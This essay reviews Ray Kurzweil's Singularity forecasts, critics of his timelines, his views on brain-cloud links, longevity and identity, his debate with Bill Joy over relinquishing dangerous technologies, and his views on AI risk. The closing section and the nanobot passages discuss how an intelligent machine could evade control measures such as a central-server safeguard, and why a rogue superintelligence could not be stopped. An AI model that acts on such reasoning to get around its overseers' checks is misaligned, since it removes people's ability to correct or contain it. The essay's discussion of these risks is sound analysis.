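Researchers cannot tell from the price of computing what program to run. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, makes this point with an example adapted from Vinge, arguing that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. The neuroscientist David Linden objected to the brain-scanning argument on similar grounds, saying that Kurzweil confuses data about the brain with insight into it. Data may grow exponentially, but Linden thinks insight grows only linearly. He gives the example of genetics, where sequencing became vastly cheaper while understanding advanced slowly.

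In 2011, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves named this objection the "complexity brake", in an argument quoted by Walsh (2016) in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. They argued that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more and more specialized knowledge and increasingly complicated theories to describe it. Allen and Greaves expected this to slow research on how the mind works. In terms of Kurzweil's model, each new piece of knowledge would take more work than the last, so dW/dt would fall below cW.

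Kurzweil had already argued in 2005 that the essential ideas behind intelligence can be stated briefly. The principles behind speech recognition fit into a few pages of formulas, and he put the genetic difference between a chimpanzee and a human at only a few hundred thousand bytes. If such a small change gave us language and science, he reasons, the design can't be hopelessly complicated. This is a fair reply to the claim that nobody could ever understand the brain, but a weaker one to doubts about how soon we will, because a short formula can take a century to find. The genetic comparison also starts from a chimpanzee, which already has a very sophisticated brain.

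The brake matters less if engineers can build intelligence without understanding it. In 2001 Kurzweil suggested training large neural networks, programs loosely modeled on neurons, to understand language and then having them read all of the world's literature. This suggestion has held up better than what he wrote about brain scanning, since today's language models learn from text in much this way. But he considered copying the brain more promising, and he relied on it most for his 2029 date. Progress in AI came by a different route, so if the date turns out right, it will be partly by luck.

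In 2016 Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, although he is often listed among Kurzweil's opponents. He doubts that runaway growth would follow. He argues that being good at a task differs from being good at improving yourself, and points out that people learn new skills far more easily than they learn to learn better. He also expects diminishing returns. If a machine's first improvement adds half its starting intelligence, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, it can improve itself forever without becoming more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start.

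This matters more for the 2045 prediction than for the 2029 one, because Kurzweil relies on machines to keep up the pace once unaided people are too slow. In 2016, Walsh supported his view by observing that deep learning systems had done nothing to improve deep learning, the method behind most recent AI. That was reasonable then, but AI systems now do a good deal of AI research, so only his argument from diminishing returns still needs an answer.

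### Whether the curve has to continue

Modis, whose clusters of events Kurzweil had used, became one of his critics. He says that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential, and that real growth follows a logistic function, the mathematical form of the S-curve. The early part of a logistic curve is nearly identical to an exponential, so early data can't be used to distinguish them. World population and American oil production once seemed to be rising exponentially, but both later leveled off.

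Modis particularly objects to Kurzweil's claim that we are reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth turns explosive. If the process is logistic, he says, the quantity will grow only about another hundredfold from there. Even a true exponential has no special point where growth takes off, and the apparent knee depends on where the chart ends. A chart of 2ˣ up to x = 10 appears to turn sharply upward at around 7, while a chart up to 20 appears to turn at around 17.

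Kurzweil accepts that each computing technology levels off but denies that progress in computing must level off with it. By his count, a new way of computing has replaced an exhausted one four times, so he expects a fifth replacement. Physics leaves plenty of room for further growth, since the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 10⁵⁰ calculations per second. But this distant limit means only that growth could continue, and engineers still have to find a way to build each new kind of machine.

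This kind of reasoning has gone badly wrong before. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general, which he later extended to human thought. According to Fisher and Severini, he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. Kurzweil has far better data, and computing has kept growing through several changes of technology, but he too extrapolates from one measured quantity to progress in general.

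The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, found that step unconvincing. He thought that progress outside computing and communications had become very slow, and that only Kurzweil's appeal to Moore's law was worth taking seriously. As an example, he noted that his copy of the book took six weeks to reach him in Australia, about as long as a steamship would have needed in his great-grandfather's day. One commenter pointed out that publishing rights had caused the delay, but Quiggin's broader point doesn't depend on this example.

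Tyler Emerson, who defended the book in the comments, replied that computing had grown exponentially for a hundred years through five technologies, so the burden of proof fell on anyone who expected the growth to stop. Another reader answered that plenty of things go on for hundreds of years and then stop. Emerson conceded that such trends are more useful for showing the general direction than for predicting when the Singularity will happen. That is a large concession, because the dates set Kurzweil apart from other people who expect superhuman machines.

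Quiggin then asked how cheap computing affects the rest of the economy. His answer depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage increase in how much people buy when the price falls by 1 percent. If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper over twenty years and the elasticity is 1, people spend as much on it as before. At 1.2 they spend about four times as much, and at 0.8 about a quarter as much. If the elasticity stays above 1, computing takes up a growing share of the economy and growth speeds up. If it stays below 1, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy continues much as before. Growth at the familiar rate of about 3 percent a year requires an elasticity very close to 1, which he called a knife-edge.

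Quiggin added that some problems, such as weather forecasting, need exponentially more computing for each equal step of improvement, so the exponential growth in computing that Kurzweil predicts would bring only linear gains on them. He concluded that the Singularity was still best considered science fiction, but that even a small chance of such rapid growth was worth planning for.

Quiggin reposted the piece in *Singularity review repost* (2012) and saw little need to change it. He published it again as *The Singularity has been postponed* (October 2026), with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The part about elasticity has held up much better than the subtitle, which is a joke about forecasts that never get any closer. The 2005 text contains no argument for twenty years.

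### What current data add

The next technology on Kurzweil's list has not yet replaced the silicon chip. The seven most recent points on a version of his chart extended to 120 years are all Nvidia graphics processors, which are silicon chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. These points support his decision to track the price of computing rather than the size of transistors. They give less support to his claim that a new technology arrives when the old one reaches its limits, because so far engineers have continued the trend largely by reorganizing silicon chips.

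The argument now centers on spending, the other growing quantity in Kurzweil's model. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), Quiggin applies his elasticity question to the companies building data centers. The price of running AI models is falling steeply and demand is rising fast, but he doubts that demand will rise fast enough to pay for the investment. He thinks it a little more likely that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, though he admits that no one can be sure. If he is right, investors will stop increasing their spending, and computing power will no longer follow Kurzweil's double exponential, which depends on that growth.

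Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI has been improving faster but that each additional unit of progress costs more research money. They also estimate that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. Their findings resemble the square-root version of Kurzweil's model, in which growth stays exponential only if spending also grows exponentially.

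The same article reports a finding more favorable to Kurzweil's general idea. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, studied the AI company Anthropic and found that its progress sped up in late 2025. The amount of computing used to train its models had not started growing faster, so METR ruled that out as the cause. It guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration came from AI helping with the research. Noahpinion cautions that METR relied on Anthropic's private data and its own internal measure of ability, so outsiders must take much of the finding on trust. If the finding holds up, it is an example of Kurzweil's idea that each stage builds the tools for the next. It would also make the price of computing a poor guide to dates, because AI progress would be speeding up without faster growth in computing.

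## What future do his books promise, and what changed between 1999 and 2024?

Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI for 2029 since *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He added a prediction of the Singularity for 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). His expectations of what will happen around those dates have changed more than the dates themselves.

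| Subject | 1999 | 2005 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining with machines | Direct neural links by 2029, full merger by 2099 | Nanobots in the brain in the 2020s, a mostly machine mind by the 2040s | A link from the neocortex to the cloud in the 2030s |
| Survival | Life expectancy above 100 by 2019 and 120 by 2029 | Genetic medicine and nanobots stop aging | Medicine starts adding more than a year of life per year lived |
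| Identity and consciousness | A person is a pattern that could run on other hardware | The same, with no objective test for consciousness | If a machine might be conscious, people should treat it as conscious |
| Work and income | Machines take jobs, but more and better ones appear | Technology can overcome poverty, and virtual reality frees people to live anywhere | Many workers lose out, and AI's wealth pays for a stronger safety net |

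### Linking the brain to the cloud

In the 2005 book, nanobots first travel through the bloodstream as medicine. Later, more advanced ones signal to neurons to sharpen the senses, create virtual reality from inside the nervous system and help with memory.

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil puts more weight on remote computers. He wants to connect the upper levels of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to "virtual neurons in the cloud", which are simulated neurons running in data centers. He sees the neocortex as a hierarchy in which each level handles more abstract ideas than the one below, so he thinks adding levels on top would allow thoughts too abstract for an unaided brain. In his March 2025 talk in Barcelona, he said people would not know whether an answer came from their own neurons or from the machine.

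This plan would put much of a person's mind on someone else's computers. Kurzweil had already accepted in 2005 that governments would sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor the software in people's brains, and he hoped for a balance between safety and privacy. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, a mixed review of the 2024 book in The New Republic, faults him for showing little suspicion of either states or companies. Meta, for example, had a prototype that reportedly predicted the words its users were thinking with 97 percent accuracy, and Kurzweil's only regret was that the company stopped work on it.

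The devices in human trials do much less than his predictions require. In an October 2024 podcast with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil pointed to Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. Two paralyzed patients were using its device to control a computer. He conceded that using the device is unlike using your own mind, because looking something up takes five or ten seconds, while a thought simply appears. Clinical work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly involved implants that help people with paralysis control a computer or speak. Nobody has shown nanobots exchanging signals with neurons in a living person's brain.

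Moving a cursor also tests only half of the idea. The software learns which patterns of firing go with which intended movements, so signals need to travel only out of the brain. A brain that thinks with the help of the cloud must also receive ideas, and no one knows how to write an idea into the cortex. Size is another problem, as David Linden also objected. A nanobot as big as a blood cell could travel through a capillary, but it could not fit between neurons, where the gaps are far smaller.

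### What moved while the dates stayed fixed

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil expected software to be running in people's brains in the 2020s. He now expects the brain link in the 2030s, which leaves less time before 2045. He has also lowered the requirement for 2045, from a billionfold gain in the 2005 book to an expansion of "many millions-fold" in the 2024 book. The figures may not measure quite the same thing, but at the new book's reported pace of one doubling every sixteen months, a thousandfold reduction takes about 13 years off the time needed.

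Diamandis asked Kurzweil why the Singularity should take until 2045 if machines match people by 2029 and keep doubling in power. Kurzweil answered that the Singularity also requires people to merge with the machines. He rejected a sudden intelligence explosion, saying progress would stay exponential, though fast enough to seem similar. His explanation for the gap doesn't depend on the price of computing, but it makes 2045 depend on neural engineering, where he has already postponed a prediction.

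Much of Kurzweil's evidence for 2029 used to come from brain scanning, but now it comes from language models and other forecasters. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected human-level machines around 2060. In May 2022 the consensus on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was also 2029. It later moved as early as 2026, which he jokes made him one of the slow forecasters. Metaculus (July 2026) showed August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. His date is therefore within the range of current forecasts, though agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence than a working machine would be.

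### Longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil's main forecast about survival is longevity escape velocity, the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. According to The New Republic, he predicts in the 2024 book that people will start to reach it this decade. In Barcelona he said it would happen around 2032.

Kurzweil estimates that a diligent person now regains about four months of life expectancy for each year lived, a net loss of eight months. If someone had 20 years left in 2025 and the amount regained rose steadily to twelve months by 2032, they would lose about two years and four months by then. After that, their remaining life expectancy would grow. He does not call this immortality, since people could still die in accidents.

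By his own figures, life expectancy was 40 in 1900 and is now approaching 80. That is also an average gain of about four months a year, so it shows no sign of the tripling he needs by 2032. Much of the historical gain also came from preventing deaths in childhood, which adds nothing to the remaining years of a 70-year-old. His 1999 forecast of a life expectancy above 100 by 2019 was more than twenty years too high. He offers his own health as an encouraging example, since a drug has cut his "bad" cholesterol to 10 and he has an artificial pancreas for his diabetes. These are real advances in treating two diseases, but slowing aging itself would take something else.

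### Patterns, copies and "You 2"

Whether any of this counts as survival depends on what a person is. Kurzweil's view, which he calls patternism, is that a person is a pattern of matter and energy that continues over time, whatever particular matter makes it up. In *What Is Your Question?*, Kurzweil (2002) points out that the body keeps replacing its molecules, even in neurons that last for decades. He compares a person to the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years even though the water is always new.

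Copying creates the main difficulty. Suppose someone scans you while you sleep and builds an exact duplicate, which the 2024 book calls "You 2". It has all your memories and believes it is you. If having the pattern were enough, you and You 2 would both be the person who went to bed, and so would be the same person. But you are in different places, having different experiences. Kurzweil accepts this objection. He writes that if someone told him in the morning that the copy was working and his old body was no longer necessary, he "may beg to differ".

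He then considers gradual replacement. Nanobots swap a tiny part of your brain for an artificial equivalent, and you are still there. They keep swapping parts until nothing biological remains, and you don't seem to vanish at any step. Yet the result is the same as if someone had made You 2 and destroyed the original, which he has agreed would be the end of you. Ordinary biology also replaces our parts gradually, so the argument seems to imply that everyone is constantly being replaced by a lookalike. He presents this as an unsolved dilemma in both 2002 and 2005, though in 2005 he adds that he remains a patternist.

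Kurzweil answers the dilemma by saying that he is an evolving pattern, which changes without a break. The essay *This is your brain on neural implants* applies this to the merger, arguing that gradually adding artificial parts will disturb our identity no more than the natural replacement of cells does. This reply is reasonable because the dilemma assumes that only the end result matters, and someone who thinks an unbroken history matters can reject that. But if survival depends on how the change happens, two people could end up with identical machine brains, one having survived and the other having died, and neither could tell which had happened to them.

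The reply also undermines a promise in the books. In 1999 Kurzweil wrote that people would become software and live as long as they made frequent backups, and in his 2024 book he still looks forward to backing up our brains. But a backup is a copy, and in 2005 he applied this reasoning to cryonics, the freezing of people who have just died in the hope of reviving them later. He concluded that a person rebuilt from new materials would be someone else. By the same argument, restoring your backup would give your family someone just like you, but you would still be dead.

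Even gradual replacement helps only if the new parts can support consciousness. Kurzweil thinks consciousness likely comes from the way the brain arranges information, so the material shouldn't matter. The New Republic quotes his analogy with a picture file, which looks the same whether it is stored on a floppy disk or a USB drive. The philosopher John Searle, reviewing the 1999 book, argued that simulating a process doesn't reproduce it, since a computer that simulates digestion can't digest a pizza. The analogy favors Kurzweil because a digital picture is nothing but information, while the dispute is over whether experience is too.

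In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that machines would claim to be conscious so convincingly that people would believe them. He described this as a matter of psychology and politics, not a philosophical argument. He now goes further. According to the Cato Institute's reviewer, he borrows panprotopsychism from the philosopher David Chalmers and interprets it to mean that consciousness is a fundamental force, which complex information processing awakens. He also proposes that if something might plausibly be conscious, we should assume it is, to avoid tormenting a sentient being. That rule is sensible for deciding how to treat a machine, but someone deciding whether to become one would be safer assuming the opposite, because wrongly assuming the machine is conscious could mean their death.

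### Work and universal basic income

In 1999 Kurzweil expected machines to take enough jobs to provoke a new Luddite movement, but also a net gain of jobs, and better ones. In the 2024 book he is more worried about the transition, and cites a 2023 estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that current technology could automate tasks that fill 63 percent of working time in developed economies. According to the Cato Institute's reviewer, Kurzweil thinks half of this automation could happen by 2030 if companies adopt AI quickly, while McKinsey did not expect that until 2045.

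Many displaced workers would not be able to retrain in time. Kurzweil expects AI to create enough wealth for a stronger safety net, including universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He admits that the money would not replace the sense of purpose people get from a job. Even if that wealth made the payments affordable, governments would still have to tax and distribute it.

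He also expects incomes to buy more. In Barcelona he said information technology gets 50 percent cheaper each year and will lower the price of everything, including housing and clothing, as information becomes the main value in products. How far prices fall depends heavily on how much of each price is for information. If information accounts for $20 of a $100 product and only that part halves every year, the product costs about $81 after five years and never less than $80. Much of the price of a house in an expensive city is for land rather than information.

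The New Republic reports that Kurzweil thinks stagnant pay is misleading because it leaves out the enormous value people get from social media. He also thinks gig work offers more flexibility and leisure than people's earlier options. The reviewer sums up this attitude as "let them eat TikTok".

### How reviewers received the 2024 book

The Cato Institute's reviewer was mostly favorable and largely shares Kurzweil's view that people should not need permission to innovate. But the reviewer thought the brain link might remind people of the Borg, the *Star Trek* collective that absorbs people against their will, and worried about social stability while workers lose their jobs.

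Becca Rothfeld was much harsher in the Washington Post in June 2024. She called the book "careless and careening" and full of "shameless simplifications", and thought some of its prophecies read like messianic religious texts. Fisher and Severini list several earlier critics, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also accused Kurzweil of arguing like a believer. Kurzweil has encouraged the comparison, answering "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

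The New Republic's reviewer found Kurzweil remarkably accurate on computing power but thought the chapters on social and economic disruption were the weakest. The left-leaning magazine's reviewer and a libertarian think tank's reviewer had the same complaint about government surveillance, although the two organizations rarely agree about technology.

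## How did Kurzweil answer Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies?

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, was one of the first readers of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and he found it frightening. In the autumn of 1998 he and Kurzweil spoke at the same technology conference. Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil joined them and resumed an argument that he and Searle had begun on a panel. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or merge with them, and Searle answered that robots could not be conscious. Kurzweil then gave Joy part of the unpublished book.

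In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) recalls feeling sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers. The passage in Kurzweil's book that troubled him most was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, though the book names him only on the next page. It describes two futures. In one, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is too complicated for people to run and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. In the other, a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter. Joy thought him criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage. He began handing the book to friends and watching how they reacted when they learned who had written the passage.

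### Joy's argument

Joy worried about genetics, nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics (including AI), which he called GNR. He contrasted them with the weapons of the 20th century, which governments mostly developed in military laboratories. A nuclear bomb takes rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programs tended to need large facilities. Companies were developing GNR for profit, and Joy expected that a small group would eventually need only knowledge to misuse it. Unlike bombs, the products could also copy themselves, so one machine or germ could become billions.

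Joy feared a disaster from each technology. A biologist might engineer a plague, perhaps one that killed selectively. Intelligent robots, which he thought possible by 2030, might displace humans. Nanobots might escape and convert living matter into more nanobots, a scenario called "gray goo".

Kurzweil took gray goo seriously, and in his 2005 book he calculated how fast it could spread. Replacing all living matter would take about 10³⁹ nanobots, which a single nanobot could produce in 130 doublings, or about three and a half hours at 100 seconds per doubling. He thought a real outbreak would take weeks to circle the globe because nanobots travel slowly. But an attacker could first spread nanobots thinly everywhere, using one carbon atom in every thousand trillion, and then set them all to copying at once. They would consume all living matter in fifty doublings, or less than an hour and a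 half, with less than 2 percent of it gone ten minutes before the end.

Joy first considered other ways to avoid the danger. He thought settling space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow the settlers. He didn't trust defensive shields either. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, made of nanobots that would destroy dangerous ones. Joy answered that it might attack the living things it was supposed to protect, as happens in autoimmune disease. The only option he saw left was relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up research that is too dangerous.

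Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Such weapons would be hard to invent but easy to copy, so inventing them would have made the country less safe. Treaties against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed. Joy admitted that checking compliance would be harder for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because the same work has commercial uses. Inspectors would need access to companies' laboratories and computer networks, and scientists would have to be willing to report their colleagues. The precedent is weaker than he made it sound, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons program.

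Joy never listed the research he wanted stopped. He hoped people would first agree on where they wanted to go and then see what they could give up.

### Why Kurzweil rejected a broad ban

Several critics doubted that the dangers were real or that anyone could foresee them. Brown and Duguid compared Joy's warning with the 1950s, when enthusiasts predicted a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected the apocalypse. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos pointed out that people still can't agree whether cars were a good thing on balance, so they can hardly judge inventions in advance. He also saw no reason why faster chips would be smarter, according to the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. The transhumanist philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), accused Joy of ignoring people who had already thought hard about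 these problems.

Kurzweil agreed with Joy that the dangerous technologies were feasible, but disagreed about the remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) says he often ended up defending Joy against skeptics and had helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention. Joy quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", a startling figure for an optimist because it allows for a nearly even chance of failure.

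Kurzweil first objected that stopping all bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the technology would abandon millions of people with cancer and other diseases. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he added that giving up technological progress would be economic suicide for a person, a company or a country.

He also argued that nobody could ban nanotechnology as a field, because it is where the shrinking of all technology leads. He estimated in 2003 that machine parts were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, or about 175 in volume. Hundreds of separate projects drove the trend, and he thought only a totalitarian world government could stop them all. Even that would probably fail, he thought, because the work would continue underground. Terrorists would still have the deadly knowledge, while responsible scientists would lack the tools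 to build defenses.

The argument from shrinking is sound for chips, whose features are now a few nanometers across. It is much weaker for machines that copy themselves, because somebody has to design those on purpose. By 2026 nobody had built a self-replicating nanobot of the kind Joy feared. A government could therefore ban self-replicating machines without restricting chips.

Kurzweil's argument that a ban would drive dangerous research underground depends on who is doing the research. A large state can run a secret program for decades, as the Soviet Union did. But the small groups that worried Joy would rely on methods and equipment from open science and industry, which a ban would also slow. Whether a ban would hurt attackers or defenders more depends on the technology, and Kurzweil mostly assumed the answer.

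Kurzweil was also attacking a broader proposal than Joy's. He described Joy as wanting to halt progress in whole fields such as nanotechnology, whereas Joy wrote of limiting "certain kinds of knowledge". Kurzweil partly acknowledged this when he wrote that, if they disagreed at all, it was over the "granularity of relinquishment", or how narrowly to define what should be given up.

### What he would give up

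Kurzweil supported what he called fine-grained relinquishment. His main example came from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. Under its guidelines, researchers should not build anything that can replicate in a natural environment.

He also favored a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions. In the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's broadcast architecture, a machine has to get the codes for copying itself from a secure central server. It doesn't pass them on to its copies, so every generation depends on the server, and the operators can stop all further copying by shutting it off. Living cells can't work this way because each one carries its own DNA.

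Kurzweil acknowledged that an attacker could get around this by altering the machines to keep the codes. Designers could give the machines too little memory to hold a full set, but the attacker could add more. Encryption might help, though people had easily broken the copy protection on music files. He concluded that such rules would probably prevent accidents but would not stop a determined enemy.

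Kurzweil put more faith in defense, including the planetary immune system that Joy had rejected. To Joy's objection that such a system could attack the biosphere, as in an autoimmune disease, Kurzweil replied that people get autoimmune diseases too, yet would die within weeks without an immune system. This is less convincing than it sounds, because people need immune systems to fight germs that are already everywhere, while the planet has no rogue nanobots until somebody builds them.

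Kurzweil's ban on machines that replicate in nature creates another difficulty, because he exempted probes exploring other planetary systems and the immune system itself. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas thought that factories unable to copy themselves could supply enough defenders. Kurzweil agreed for the early stages but expected that defenders would eventually have to replicate, which would put the forbidden kind of machine all over the world. He acknowledged the problem in a dialogue in the 2005 book. Charles Darwin asks what happens if a hacker reprograms the defenders to multiply without end, and the character Ray replies that we'll have to be careful about that.

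### Computer viruses and Asilomar

Kurzweil's favorite example of defenders keeping up with a new threat was the computer virus, a self-replicating program that had not existed a few decades earlier. People once feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through, but programmers found a defense against each new one, in an industry with almost no regulation. In 2000 he estimated the damage from viruses at much less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit of computers and networks.

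One objection is that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. Kurzweil thought this strengthened his case, because fewer people would release a lethal replicator and society would fight it much harder. He may be right about both, but a stronger response may not be faster. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines in a day, and a user can wipe an infected computer and restore the files. A new vaccine takes months at best, and deaths can't be reversed. Kurzweil accepted part of this, noting that the maker of an antiviral drug needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration while a bioterrorist does not. He wanted faster approval and much more money for general antiviral treatments.

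The comparison has a deeper problem. Defenses against computer viruses grew by trial and error, one attack at a time, and Kurzweil expected defenses against nanobots to grow the same way. Yet he also wrote in 2005, correctly, that people can't rely on trial and error against existential risks, because they might not survive a single failure.

The comparison with computer viruses only partly applies to AI. It works fairly well when people misuse AI systems no smarter than the defenders, because the defenders can study each attack and use similar tools. It fails for systems that can outthink the defenders. The contest between virus writers and antivirus programmers stays roughly even because both are human, and Kurzweil concedes that a greater intelligence will always get around a lesser one's barriers.

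His other precedent comes from genetics. In the 1970s biologists learned to move genes from one organism to another, and some feared that a laboratory might put the gene for a poison into a germ as contagious as the common cold. The biologists Maxine Singer and Paul Berg suggested a moratorium, which lasted about ten months, until scientists agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in California in 1975. The guidelines banned certain experiments and required both physical containment, such as sealed laboratories, and biological containment, such as microbes too weak to survive outside. Kurzweil wrote thirty years later that researchers had followed the guidelines strictly and that nobody had reported an accident.

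Asilomar is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's claims that a ban would require a totalitarian state and drive the work underground, because scientists across a whole field stopped a line of research without either happening. The pause was short and covered only some experiments, so it is a good example of the narrow relinquishment he favored, but it could equally be an example of what Joy wanted.

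The conditions are less favorable for AI. In the 1970s few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and companies had little money at stake. The biologists could also name the dangerous experiments in advance. Companies now lead AI research and compete hard, and developers sometimes discover what a general-purpose system can do only after training it. It is also easier to contain a bacterium than software whose value comes largely from being connected to other systems. A limited pause with stated conditions for starting again transfers best to AI, and Kurzweil did allow in 2005 that targeted, temporary moratoriums might sometimes be necessary.

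### Testimony to Congress

Kurzweil took this case to Congress on 9 April 2003, when the House Science Committee was considering a bill to fund nanotechnology. The House Science Committee's *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) lists up to $350 million for research at the National Science Foundation. The committee summarized Joy's essay in its charter for the hearing but noted that many experts considered it closer to science fiction.

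Kurzweil told the House Science Committee that engineered germs were a more immediate danger than nanobots (*The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003). He thought existing safety rules were enough for near-term products such as nanoparticles. He also suggested spending 3 to 5 percent of the nanotechnology budget on ethical, legal and social questions, as the Human Genome Project had done.

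Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, was less comfortable with nanoparticles and told the committee that talk of nanobots distracted people from environmental risks. Sunscreens already put nanoscale ceramics on people's skin, and nobody knew whether that was a cause for concern. She reminded members of asbestos and the pesticide DDT, whose harms came to light only after industries had grown up around them. Her warning was the more useful one for the products Congress could act on in 2003.

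Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, also testified. Winner (2003) wrote afterward that he alone had questioned the basic reasons for supporting nanotechnology over other national needs. He had proposed that panels of ordinary citizens assess the technology, and a month later he reported with some surprise that the bill the House had just passed included the idea.

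Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that he had also urged Congress to spend tens of billions of dollars a year, less than 1 percent of the economy, on defensive technology. He wanted, among other things, a worldwide program of random, confidential blood tests to catch unknown germs before they caused an epidemic.

### The 1918 flu genome

In October 2005, Kurzweil and Joy together opposed the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. Scientists had reconstructed the virus, and the US government had put its full genome in GenBank, a public database, as the journal *Science* required for publishing the research. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005), on Kurzweil's own website, reported his demand for the genome's immediate removal.

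Eight days later, on 17 October, the two men published a joint article in the *New York Times*. The blog Boing Boing (2005) reprinted the opening, in which they called the decision "extremely foolish". In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) considered the genome more dangerous than the design for an atomic bomb for two reasons. A bomb maker still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, while someone with the genome could modify an ordinary flu virus. A bomb in a city might kill a million people, while a highly contagious virus could kill tens of millions or more.

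Kurzweil and Joy proposed that scientists could publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might explain the virus's deadliness, but share its full sequence only with researchers who gave security assurances. They did not ask anyone to stop studying the virus. They also wanted international agreements on such publications and a new Manhattan Project to develop defenses against viruses. The Foresight Institute passed on these proposals to its readers, including the call to put "more stones on the defensive side". The article combined Joy's fear of dangerous knowledge with Kurzweil's preference for narrow limits and strong defenses.

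It also complicates what Kurzweil had told Congress two years earlier, that defenders had controlled computer viruses because knowledge about them was widely available, and that restricting it would have made matters worse. Supporters of publishing the genome argued much the same, saying that scientists everywhere could use it to prepare for future pandemics. Kurzweil's two positions are consistent if openness helps mainly when defenders can act on information faster than attackers, which was true of software but hardly of influenza in 2005.

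The coronavirus pandemic shows that the risks and benefits of publishing a pathogen's genome depend on the circumstances. Scientists in China published the new virus's genome in January 2020, and vaccine developers started working from it within days. Because the virus was already spreading, publication gave an attacker almost nothing. The 1918 flu strain no longer circulated, so publishing its genome offered an attacker something otherwise very hard to get. Even with the coronavirus genome available, vaccines took about eleven months to reach the public. That was remarkably quick by past standards, but more than a million people had already died.

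## What has Kurzweil said about the danger of AI itself?

Kurzweil's plans for surviving engineered germs and rogue nanobots rely on defenders at least as clever as the threat. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he admitted that he had no such plan for machines cleverer than people. Since then he has become more supportive of technical safety research and some regulation. He is still optimistic mainly because he thinks AI grows out of human civilization and will merge with us, so there will be no separate rival to fight.

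### What he conceded in 2005

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil discusses the dangers of "strong AI", meaning AI at or above the human level. He points out that the broadcast architecture, his safeguard against runaway nanobots, relies on a central server and works only because nanobots are stupid. An intelligent machine, he says, would find a way around the server.

Kurzweil then discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was trying to work out how to build "Friendly AI", a system that stays benevolent toward humanity even as it rewrites its own design. Yudkowsky warned that nobody could recall a self-improving machine, so its designers would have to get it right the first time. Kurzweil repeats this warning but doesn't explain how they could do so.

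Kurzweil concludes that "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable in this area", reasoning that a greater intelligence will always get around measures devised by a lesser one.

Kurzweil proposed a social strategy instead. He thought AI would best absorb widely shared values in an open market, since customers would have to accept each small step. He feared that secret government programs would push development underground and let the dangerous uses win out. He also wanted people to practice liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge and diversity, so that machines developed in such a society would reflect those values. He acknowledged that this was vague and called the strategy "certainly not foolproof".

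In a journal article the next year, Kurzweil (2006) argued that AI is the hardest danger to defend against. Nanobots could protect us from engineered viruses, and intelligent machines could protect us from rogue nanobots, but he saw no such protection from a rogue intelligence greater than our own. If such a system were bent on destroying you, he wrote, "there is really not much you can do about it". He also wrote that a strong AI would have a copy of its own design, which it could improve in a loop that might become very rapid. This idea is close to Good's intelligence explosion, which Kurzweil played down in his 2024 conversation with Diamandis.

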